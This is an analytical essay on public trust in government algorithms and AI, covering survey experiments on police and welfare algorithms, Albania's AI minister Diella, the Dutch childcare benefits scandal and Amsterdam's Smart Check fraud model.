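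This evidence suggests that if the sheriff experiment were repeated today, Republicans would favour the sheriff over the FBI by less than 0.64 points, and strong Democrats would now favour the sheriff. Respondents overall would probably still prefer the sheriff. In a poll by The Argument during Trump's second term, 81% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats viewed local police favourably, well above either party's rating of the FBI in Pew's 2025 survey. If the differences between the parties did not change at all, something more durable than partisanship, such as a dislike of central government, must have caused them.

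### Does it matter whether the algorithm works?

The sheriff experiment varied the agency but not how well the tool worked. In Germany, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, randomly varied the algorithm's performance and measured how much people trusted the institutions behind it. Their 2,661 respondents came from an online panel designed to represent Germans aged 18 to 74. They submitted the paper in October 2021, so the survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

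Half of the respondents considered an algorithm that predicted burglaries from past crimes, so that police could watch high-risk areas more closely. The rest considered one that predicted skin cancer from health data, so that doctors could screen high-risk patients more often. Everyone looked through several example algorithms, which detected 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries or cancers for one randomly chosen group and 85%, 90% or 95% for the other.

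Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements about adopting such algorithms, and the researchers combined the ratings into an acceptance score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.62 for policing and 0.66 for skin cancer. Raising the detection rate from about 10% to about 90% increased acceptance by only about 0.03. Among people with similar personalities, backgrounds and attitudes to technology, those with the highest level of trust in the relevant institutions scored 0.11 to 0.12 higher for policing than those with the lowest, and 0.15 to 0.17 higher for skin cancer.

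Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that performance matters much less than trust, but their comparison slightly favors trust, because few people are at either extreme of trust. A common remedy is to compare the effects of a one-standard-deviation change in each. The standard deviation of trust is 0.23 for policing and 0.20 for skin cancer. For the detection rate it is 0.5, because half of the respondents saw the low rates (coded 0) and half saw the high ones (coded 1).

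| Change | Policing | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from lowest to highest | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Trust, by one standard deviation | 0.025 to 0.028 | 0.030 to 0.034 |
| Detection rate, from about 10% to about 90% | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Detection rate, by one standard deviation | 0.015 | 0.010 to 0.015 |

By this measure, trust matters nearly twice as much as performance for policing, and two to three times as much for skin cancer. But the detection rate had only two possible values, and one standard deviation is half the difference between them, which doesn't match any real improvement in an algorithm. Making the burglary algorithm nine times better at finding burglaries, the full difference, went with about the same gain in acceptance as one standard deviation more trust. Both gains are small, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of acceptance.

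Such a huge improvement still had surprisingly little effect. One reason may be that a detection rate means little on its own. An algorithm that marked every street in Germany as high-risk would detect 100% of burglaries but be useless, so a sensible person would also want to know about false alarms. Respondents also had no benchmark. Real burglary algorithms detect fewer than 10% of crimes, according to research cited by Wenzelburger and colleagues, but someone who doesn't know this can't tell whether 15% is good. Many people also skimmed the survey, and the median respondent spent 33 seconds on the introduction to the burglary algorithm. These results therefore don't show that people would tolerate a system they knew to be failing, and Wenzelburger and colleagues expect performance to matter more once failures become visible.

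The result for trust has a different weakness, because the researchers could not randomize trust and asked about it only after showing the examples. For policing, "trust" combined answers about parliament, the courts, the police and public administration, so the result is more about German state institutions in general than about the police. When the researchers kept only people who had spent longer than the median on the introduction, the link between trust and acceptance of the burglary algorithm was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they stopped adjusting for how much transparency people want from government, which overlaps with trust.

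Unease about technology predicted acceptance much more strongly than either trust or performance. Acceptance was about 0.6 lower among the most technophobic people than among the least for policing, and 0.4 to 0.45 lower for skin cancer. Pickering and colleagues found much the same in Britain and Japan, where believing that AI is beneficial predicted support better than trust in government did. People seem to judge police algorithms partly by the institutions behind them, but more by their own attitudes to technology.

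### What is missing without a human comparison

Neither experiment included a version without AI, so the results can't separate distrust of the agency from reactions to its use of AI. The surveys of government AI have the same limitation.

In the equation from the first section, both studies estimate the sum of b2 and b3. Suppose that trust is 1 for the sheriff and 0 for the FBI. The sheriff's lead of 0.27 points for AI could then arise in any of these ways:

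| Sheriff's lead if human analysts did the work (b2) | Extra lead with AI (b3) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0 | Transfer |
| 0.10 | +0.17 | Amplification |
| 0.40 | −0.13 | Substitution |

Only the sum, 0.27, comes from the data. The other numbers are invented, but each row describes attitudes the public could plausibly hold. In the first, people prefer sheriffs to the FBI for everything. In the second, they think AI makes a powerful national agency more dangerous, perhaps because it could search everyone's records at once. In the third, they dislike FBI agents so much that they see software as an improvement.

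The German study offers weak evidence of amplification. Its measure of acceptance ran from agreeing to adopt algorithms to preferring to leave the decision entirely to humans, so it partly compared the two. If trust only transferred, trusting people would rate officers and algorithms higher by the same amount, and trust would not predict a preference between them. Trust did predict acceptance, which would suggest amplification if people were answering by comparing algorithms with officers. But the measure also covered simple approval of the algorithm, and the published result doesn't separate approval from preference.

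It would be easy to add a human version to the sheriff experiment, in which half of the respondents read that the agency's crime analysts would decide where to send officers, with no AI involved. Estimating b3 precisely would be harder, because it is a difference between two differences and carries the random error of both. Judging by similar comparisons in Schiff and colleagues' data, its standard error would be about 0.08 points with about 4,200 respondents. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting amplification only if it were about 0.22 points (2.8 standard errors), which is most of the sheriff's total lead. Detecting an effect half as large would take around 17,000 respondents.

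### How AI changed trust in four American institutions

An earlier American experiment, reported in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023), did include a version without AI. It surveyed nationally representative samples in four waves between 2 July 2020 and 14 April 2021. Each person answered one question. Some were asked how much, on a scale from 1 to 7, they trusted the people in charge of American police precincts to do what is best for society. Others were asked the same about precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The remaining respondents were asked about hospitals, companies or government agencies, again with or without AI. Between 730 and 873 people answered each version.

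| Institution | Trust without mention of AI | Trust with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |

Using AI turned mild trust in the police into mild distrust, since 4 is the midpoint. Adding words to the question doesn't explain the drop, because mentioning mindfulness training lowered trust in the police by only 0.03 points. Other terms also reduced trust. Mentioning implicit bias training, which is supposed to make officers fairer, lowered it by 0.51 points. "Machine learning" lowered it by 0.55, noticeably less than "Artificial Intelligence", even though most modern AI relies on machine learning, so part of the drop seems to come from the name.

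Government agencies were the least trusted institution and the only one to gain trust when AI was used. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. If so, this looks like substitution. AI reduced the gap in trust between the police and government agencies from 1.48 points to 0.49, which corresponds to a b3 of about −1.

That reading has several problems. The police and government agencies differ in much more than public trust. People may associate AI with facial recognition when the police use it and with shorter queues when a government office does. Mentioning AI could also change which agencies people imagine, since "American government agencies" might suggest Washington in general, whereas agencies that use AI might suggest NASA. Or people may have averaged their opinions of the institution and of AI, which would pull high ratings down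 and low ones up even if nobody preferred a machine to an official. Hospitals and companies don't fit the pattern well either, since hospitals started with more trust than companies but lost no more of it.

The experiment also measured trust in the people in charge, not acceptance of any decision. It shows that using AI can damage an institution's reputation, which is the reverse of transfer and amplification.

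Comparing four institutions can't replace comparing people who trust and distrust the same one, for much the same reason that comparing countries couldn't. Collins and Jones asked each respondent a single question, so they couldn't know who had trusted the police beforehand. Schiff and colleagues cite an experiment by Merola and colleagues (2019) that comes closer. Among people who already trusted the police highly, a mention of licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars, lowered trust. To test amplification, researchers would need to find out whether the same mention lowers trust more or less among people who distrust the police.

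## Albania's AI minister and the preference for machines over distrusted officials

In Collins and Jones's experiment, American government agencies were the least trusted institution and the only one to gain trust from using AI. Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, has made a political bet on a similar effect. In September 2025 he put an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") in his cabinet, made it responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would end corruption in government contracts. His promise appeals to substitution, the idea that a machine should look relatively attractive to people who distrust officials.

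### The promise and the chatbot

Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders for public contracts would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times (2025). The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main duty as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Ministries would gradually hand their procurement decisions to the AI, according to *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

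Albanians had good reason to distrust officials. Seven weeks after the announcement, special anti-corruption prosecutors indicted Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku for allegedly manipulating tenders for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025).

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025), it answered questions about public services in simple language, appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress, and used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud. By September it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents. This work was useful but very different from judging whether a construction company's bid is realistic.

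The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence by February 2026 that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. If it had not, Albania's AI minister had made no decisions on tenders that people could accept or reject.

### Legal and political objections

Opposition politicians, including Gazmend Bardhi, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional, and legal experts wanted the government to clarify Diella's status. The president's decree dealt with part of the problem by giving Rama direct responsibility for Diella. This makes it clear who is accountable, but it also makes a politician responsible for a system that was supposed to keep politicians out of tenders.

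When Rama presented the new minister to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over him until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government for €1 million. She told Shehu that she had agreed to let her likeness be used only for the e-Albania chatbot and only for a year, and that she found out the avatar had been made a minister when she watched the announcement with her family. The government says her claim has no basis.

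### The agency behind the minister

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and controls Diella. According to Tirana Times, AKSHI also runs e-Albania and the state's databases and IT systems, and is under the prime minister's authority. In December 2025, a special court ordered measures against senior AKSHI officials, including house arrest.

Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews reported the accusations in August 2026, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. By then, prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology company owners, but had not yet indicted anyone. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

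The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the software. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), the journalist Katerina Sula calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money, but the charges reported so far don't establish that. An expert quoted in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* points out that the government has not interfered in the investigation.

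Still, the case exposes a weakness in the argument for substitution, because the people who write the software's instructions, choose its data and pass on its results can take bribes even if the software can't. A machine is an alternative to distrusted officials only if those officials don't control it. An Albanian who thinks AKSHI is corrupt has no obvious reason to think better of its chatbot, and she seems more likely to transfer her distrust to the chatbot than to accept it as a substitute for officials. The media scholar Mark Marku makes a point similar to Shehu's, that allegations against the institution inevitably affect the credibility of the system it manages.

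Another allegation suggests that even software that scored every bid fairly would not prevent intimidation over tenders. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

Polls on what Albanians think of Diella are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether the appointment made tenders seem more legitimate, or whether the scandal undid any gain. A useful poll would ask how people would view the same tender if the bids were evaluated by officials, by an AI under AKSHI, or by an AI under a body the government doesn't control. If people who distrust officials liked only the last option, that would suggest they care more about independence from the government than about automation.

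### From deciding to assisting

In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, according to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said Diella was being prepared to help at every stage, including technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also collect companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers. But according to the agency's announcement, humans will still make the decisions.

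The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in the new system (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026). Fourteen months after becoming a minister, Diella was still doing roughly what it did before. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* describes how it helps people find services on e-Albania and fill in forms.

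Keeping people in charge is probably sensible, and it makes errors easier to correct. But an official who makes the final decision can still take a bribe, so the original argument for using a machine no longer holds.

Rama also argued that Albanian procurement is better than its reputation. He said the share of procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025. If these figures are right, they are real progress, but they measure only competition on paper, and a rigged tender can have several bidders.

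### Red-light cameras and white police officers

Some of the best evidence for substitution comes from research on representative bureaucracy, the theory that people view public services more favourably when officials share their background. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) studied how people's attitudes change when a machine replaces the official. People might object to losing an official from their own group, but they might prefer a machine to an official from another group.

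In December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, 394 Americans (116 Black and 278 white) took a survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read the same invented news story, in which a local government was deciding whether to post police officers at a dangerous intersection or install a red-light camera. The accompanying photograph showed either two Black officers or two white officers, chosen at random. Respondents then rated how fair each option was and how much they favoured it.

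A summary by Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* gives two pairs of results for Black respondents, though it doesn't make clear which is for fairness and which for preference:

| Black respondents who rated the camera above the officers | Black officers shown | White officers shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 43% | 59% | 16 points |
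| Second pair | 45% | 69% | 24 points |

The officers' race made no significant difference to white respondents.

This is close to what substitution predicts. The camera was the same in both versions, but Black respondents found it more attractive when they had more reason to distrust the human alternative. But the sample is small. If about 58 Black respondents saw each photograph, the margin of error for either difference is about 18 points. The larger difference is fairly convincing, but the smaller one could be due to chance, even though the summary describes it as statistically significant.

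Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of being searched among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. A camera can't search a car, so people may have wanted to avoid the encounter more than they wanted a machine's judgement. That reason would not apply to a benefits claim that an official handles without meeting the claimant. A red-light camera also applies one fixed rule, so it is a poor guide to how people would feel about AI that weighs evidence.

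### Choosing who reviews a welfare application

Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same idea on welfare applications. In October 2020, 970 American adults, also from Mechanical Turk, took part in a conjoint experiment. They imagined applying for welfare and chose three times between two reviewers who would check whether applications were complete and applicants eligible. Each reviewer was either a government official or an algorithm and had less than one year, 1–4 years or 5–6 years of training. The officials' race and gender also varied at random.

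On average, respondents were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer if it was an official instead of an algorithm. Black respondents preferred officials by 16.6 points and white respondents by 11.6. Respondents seem to have cared more about the reviewer's competence than about whether it was human, since they were 29.8 points more likely to choose a reviewer with 5–6 years of training than one with less than a year.

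The researchers then looked only at choices between an official and an algorithm. They had expected minority respondents to prefer the algorithm when the official belonged to another group.

| Black respondents' choice | Official's advantage over the algorithm | Standard error | Number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black official or algorithm | 30.1 points | 14.3 | 56 |
| Non-Black official or algorithm | 10.5 points | 10.6 | 84 |

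Black respondents clearly preferred a Black official to the algorithm, but had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official of another race. Gaozhao and colleagues conclude that Black respondents may regard these two as the same. This is possible, but the data are too thin to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for non-Black officials runs from about 10 points in favour of the algorithm to 31 points in favour of the official, so there could be a substantial preference either way.

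The difference between the two rows is also uncertain, at about 20 points with a margin of error of roughly 35, so the experiment doesn't show that the official's race changed how Black respondents felt about the algorithm. Only about one reviewer in seven was an algorithm, which left few choices to analyse. A much better test would use a larger sample of Black respondents and as many algorithms as officials.

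Respondents also predicted how well each reviewer would work. The odds of rating a reviewer likely to apply equity were 38% higher for an official than for an algorithm. Respondents gave algorithms a slight advantage in efficiency, but it disappeared after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They expected no difference in how consistently each would apply the rules. This last result counts against substitution, because consistency is supposed to be what machines are best at. If people don't expect an algorithm to be more consistent than an official, they have little reason to prefer it to officials they think are biased.

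The two experiments suggest that distrust can make a machine more attractive, but perhaps only when dealing with the official is itself a risk. Both used race as a stand-in for distrust, but a Black respondent may trust a particular white officer or distrust a Black one. The experiments also did not vary the agency, so they concern distrust of the individual official more than of the institution.

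### Trusting chatbots more than politicians

Survey evidence seems to support the idea that people prefer machines to officials they distrust. In a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, 58% of respondents trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives.

The question only measures whether people trust chatbots more than their representatives, so the result isn't a mandate for AI government. People could give that answer without trusting chatbots much or being willing to let one decide anything. They mostly ask chatbots for help they can ignore, but they have to obey the laws representatives pass. Representatives also have to cast votes that disappoint many people, such as votes on taxes, and chatbots don't. And people usually choose their own chatbot, which belongs to a company rather than the government. Someone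 in Tirana could therefore trust ChatGPT more than her member of parliament and still not trust Diella.

Pickering and colleagues' survey of Britain and Japan found more support for government AI among people who trusted the government. They found a similar pattern in research on parliaments, where people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI, even when it would replace members of parliament. If distrust of politicians made people want machines, one would expect less trusting people to be more accepting.

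The two findings may still be compatible, because asking people to compare AI with politicians and asking how far they support AI measure different things. Suppose that people rate their trust in each from 0 to 100 and that 58% distrust politicians. (The ratings are invented.)

| | People who trust politicians (42%) | People who distrust politicians (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians | 65 | 15 |
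| Trust in chatbots | 45 | 30 |
| Chatbots minus politicians | −20 | +15 |

In this population, 58% of people trust chatbots more than politicians, yet average trust in chatbots is only 36 out of 100. People who trust politicians trust chatbots 15 points more than people who distrust politicians do, but the distrusting people are the ones who favour chatbots over politicians. A pollster could therefore find either pattern, depending on whether they asked about chatbots alone or asked for a comparison.

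Even a comparison can show substitution only if the researcher also knows which people trust politicians. The 58% figure alone could arise because people who distrust politicians turn to chatbots, or because most people like chatbots slightly better regardless of their politics.

When trust in politicians is close to zero, comparisons are weak evidence of support for AI, because almost anything will rank above politicians, including a chatbot that people also distrust. Someone who prefers a chatbot for this reason may be expressing contempt for politicians without wanting to be governed by software.

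The parliamentary result is harder to explain away than a result from an ordinary question about support, because a question about replacing politicians with AI already implies a comparison between the two. One explanation is that people may trust the government but not members of parliament. A person may admire the prime minister and think parliament is a waste of time. People may also assume that the government would run the AI, in which case only those who trust it would want to give it that power.

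People's ideas about democracy may also matter, a subject examined by Pascal König, who co-wrote the German study of police algorithms. People who value democracy mainly for its results could accept an AI legislator if it made better laws, while those who think citizens should govern themselves might reject it however good its laws were, even if they deeply distrusted politicians.

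## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

For more than six years, Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority, used a risk model to help choose which families its officials would investigate over their benefits. By 2019 it was clear that Toeslagen had treated thousands of innocent parents as fraudsters, and in January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the affair.

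The department wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm a leading role in the scandal. The algorithm did discriminate, which helps explain why some families came under suspicion, but it explains less about why that suspicion ruined them.

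### How the risk model selected families

About 583,000 households received childcare benefit. Toeslagen paid them in advance based on what they reported and checked the information later, which made the system easy to abuse. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Toeslagen had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and the Bulgarian case strengthened that focus.

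It started using the risk model in April 2013, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. That month it also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to help develop the model, according to a hearing of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. Toeslagen trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect examples.

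Officials then manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Toeslagen said these were in principle all those above 0.8, plus the highest of the rest. The official who received a case knew only that the system had rated it risky, not which indicators had produced the score.

The examples of incorrect applications presumably came from Toeslagen's own earlier checks. If so, whenever a strict official rejected an honest parent over a missing document, that parent's file became one of the model's examples of an incorrect application.

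The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior minister responsible for benefits, told parliament in a letter that officials had checked about 79,000 people after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. In one comparison, 21% of the selected group did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients of the benefit, and 16% had reported zero income, compared with 1%.

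### How nationality entered

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, applicants coded 1 received 8 points and those coded 0 received −1. The director of Toeslagen confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk, so presumably 1 meant Dutch and more points meant less risk, as in credit scoring. She added that not being Dutch could never produce a high risk score by itself.

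The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator in documents dated from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Toeslagen dropped it when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

Nationality has some connection with entitlement, because foreigners can receive the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it rated a German nurse who was entitled to the benefit as riskier than a Dutch colleague, other things being equal. The authority concluded that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister.

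A second indicator measured the age of a person's citizen service number. Someone born in the Netherlands receives the number as a baby, so a 40-year-old whose number is three years old has almost certainly immigrated. In its own assessment, Toeslagen described the purpose as finding out how long someone had been in the country. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported this link with nationality to the authority only in April 2022, nearly two years after the authority's report.

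Officials also used nationality without the model. In July 2013 one of them requested a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases that might indicate organised fraud. In two fraud investigations, officials requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority found this use discriminatory too.

In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen conceded that its answers had been wrong or incomplete.

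### From a flag to a debt

Being selected did not automatically cost a family its benefit, in contrast to Australia's Robodebt scheme, where a computer calculated the debts. Toeslagen held back the payment, usually asked for documents, and left the decision to an official. For childcare benefit, the checks that followed selection between 2014 and 2019 ended like this:

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
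|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 9,108 | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 5,764 | 25% |
| Benefit unchanged | 6,728 | 29% |
| Benefit raised | 1,753 | 8% |

The average benefit before a check was €9,971, and the average check reduced it by €4,488. Officials sent about 18,300 letters asking for documents and received no reply to about 7,900 of them. In nearly three-quarters of the cases where they stopped the benefit, they had not sent a reminder.

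Almost two-thirds of the checks led to a cut, but this does not show that the model was accurate, because a cut means only that the file failed the official's extremely strict test. Until the end of 2019, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, an official could stop and reclaim the benefit if some information was missing or if the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution to the childcare costs.

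Under the strict rule, for example, a parent who received €10,000 in benefit but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share could owe the full €10,000, and the same again for each earlier year with a similar gap. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €200. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

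Parents fell into debt and lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*. The fund pays for campaigns against such systems, but official inquiries describe similar harm.

### Model, law or agency

Members of the tax authority's team against organised fraud, known as CAF, give their own version of events in Beroepseer's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023). They blame the benefits law and say the first parliamentary inquiry fixated on their team, which had no power to stop anybody's benefit. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to answer their point that the compensation scheme also covers parents who suffered before 2013, when neither the CAF team nor the risk model existed.

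Of the childcare checks prompted by the model, 6,872 were on people the government has since recognised as victims. Even if each check was on a different parent, that is about a fifth of the 35,000 victims. Most victims must have come under suspicion in another way, for example because the CAF team was investigating their childminding agency.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because Toeslagen used the scores for more than selecting applications. In December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën told parliament that the scores played no part in CAF investigations, but had to correct this four months later. A screening team that helped decide when to start those investigations had been adding the scores to its assessments. Toeslagen had also used the scores in some inquiries into terrorist financing.

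The first parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, because parliament had passed an unforgiving law and the courts had for years accepted its harshest reading. A second inquiry, which the Tweede Kamer published in 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht* (blind to people and the law), found that budget choices had played a large part in making fraud policy harsher. It also examined the risk model. The human rights group Amnesty International and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) quote its conclusion that risk profiling brought certain groups to officials' attention more often as possible fraudsters.

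One way to divide the blame is to imagine removing the causes one at a time. Without the model, the strict rule would still have ruined parents, as it did before 2013. If the rule had been proportionate but the agency had still used the model, foreigners would have faced discrimination through more checks and late payments, but few would have lost their homes. If officials had sent reminders or told parents which document was missing, many would have kept their benefit even under the strict rule. So the law and the way officials and courts interpreted it seem to explain most of the severity of the harm. The agency's conduct seems to explain much of why there were so many victims, and the model seems to explain part of the unfairness in who was harmed.

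### The court ruling on SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") was a separate system run by the social affairs ministry. Public bodies could ask for a SyRI project in a particular neighbourhood. They pooled their data on residents' work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, replaced names with codes, and compared the data with a risk model. The ministry then decoded the flagged cases, examined them, and reported those that seemed worth investigating for fraud.

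Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the law did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion.

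The court objected mainly to SyRI's secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check how it worked, and residents were not automatically told that the state had processed their data. The court noted a risk of discrimination, since the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, but it did not find that SyRI discriminated, because it could not check this without the model. The state did not appeal.

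### What happened to trust

The loss of trust caused by the scandal is hard to measure because the worst revelations coincided with the pandemic. Dutch trust in government jumped in the spring of 2020, as it did in many countries, and later fell steeply. The scandal probably contributed to the fall, but so did lockdowns, and national polls don't separate the two. Two months after the government resigned, the prime minister's party won the election and gained a seat, so voters did not obviously punish those in charge.

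Comparing the affected parents' trust in the tax authority before and after the scandal would require a survey that happened to include them before anyone knew who they were, and none seems to exist. Asking them now to recall their earlier views would be unreliable. In principle, the model's cut-off score allows a better comparison. Parents who scored just above it in a given month were nearly identical to those just below it, so the difference in trust between the two groups today would be a fair estimate of the effect of being selected.

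Slow compensation may also have affected trust. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. After a full assessment of their case, about 60% received exactly that amount and 40% received more. The State Secretary for Finance told parliament that the full assessments should be finished by the end of 2025, except for parents who are hard to reach. Their cases would continue into 2026, five years after the government resigned.

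There is a little evidence that distrust spread to other agencies. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports a May 2023 survey about the city's algorithms. Amsterdam's research department invited 200 members of its survey panel, and 99 responded. Several gave the childcare scandal as a reason for their lower confidence in algorithms and in government, although the city had nothing to do with the scandal. But these were written comments from a small group, and 57% of respondents cared at all whether the city used an algorithm to make a decision.

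However, distrust of another agency does not necessarily come from the scandal. The campaign against SyRI began in 2018, before most people had heard of Toeslagen's victims. Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom also list documented cases of risk profiling by the military police, the student finance agency, the immigration service, two ministries and several municipalities. A student may distrust the student finance agency's algorithm because of what that agency itself did.

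Ceylan, a welfare recipient quoted in Kersing's (2026) doctoral dissertation, describes Dutch welfare as a trap that people leave more damaged than they entered. She wants to see every file and note the municipality keeps on her. But she is mainly angry at caseworkers, whom she calls control freaks, and their conduct could explain her anger even if the childcare benefits scandal had never happened.

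### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare fraud model in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the city wanted to "show the people in Amsterdam we do good and we do fair."

A caseworker checked each welfare application for irregularities and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over this screening and refer fewer people overall, but more of those whose applications contained errors. The city hoped this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

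The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning whose results people can take apart. In its simplest form it calculates

log-odds of needing investigation = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f15(x15)

where c is a constant, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each f is a curve that training has fitted to past cases. The model converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because the effects are simply added, an official can see how much each fact contributed, whereas Toeslagen's staff saw only that the computer had selected a case.

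Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of these applications as worth investigating, but they normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data therefore contained a much larger share of suspicious-looking applications than the model would process in practice.

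### The bias the city found and corrected

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year, which investigators re-examined without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results and calculated several measures of fairness:

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
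| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first three measures and against the Dutch by the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Foreigners were about 30% worse off by that measure. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

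Caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. Few agencies test their caseworkers' decisions for this kind of bias.

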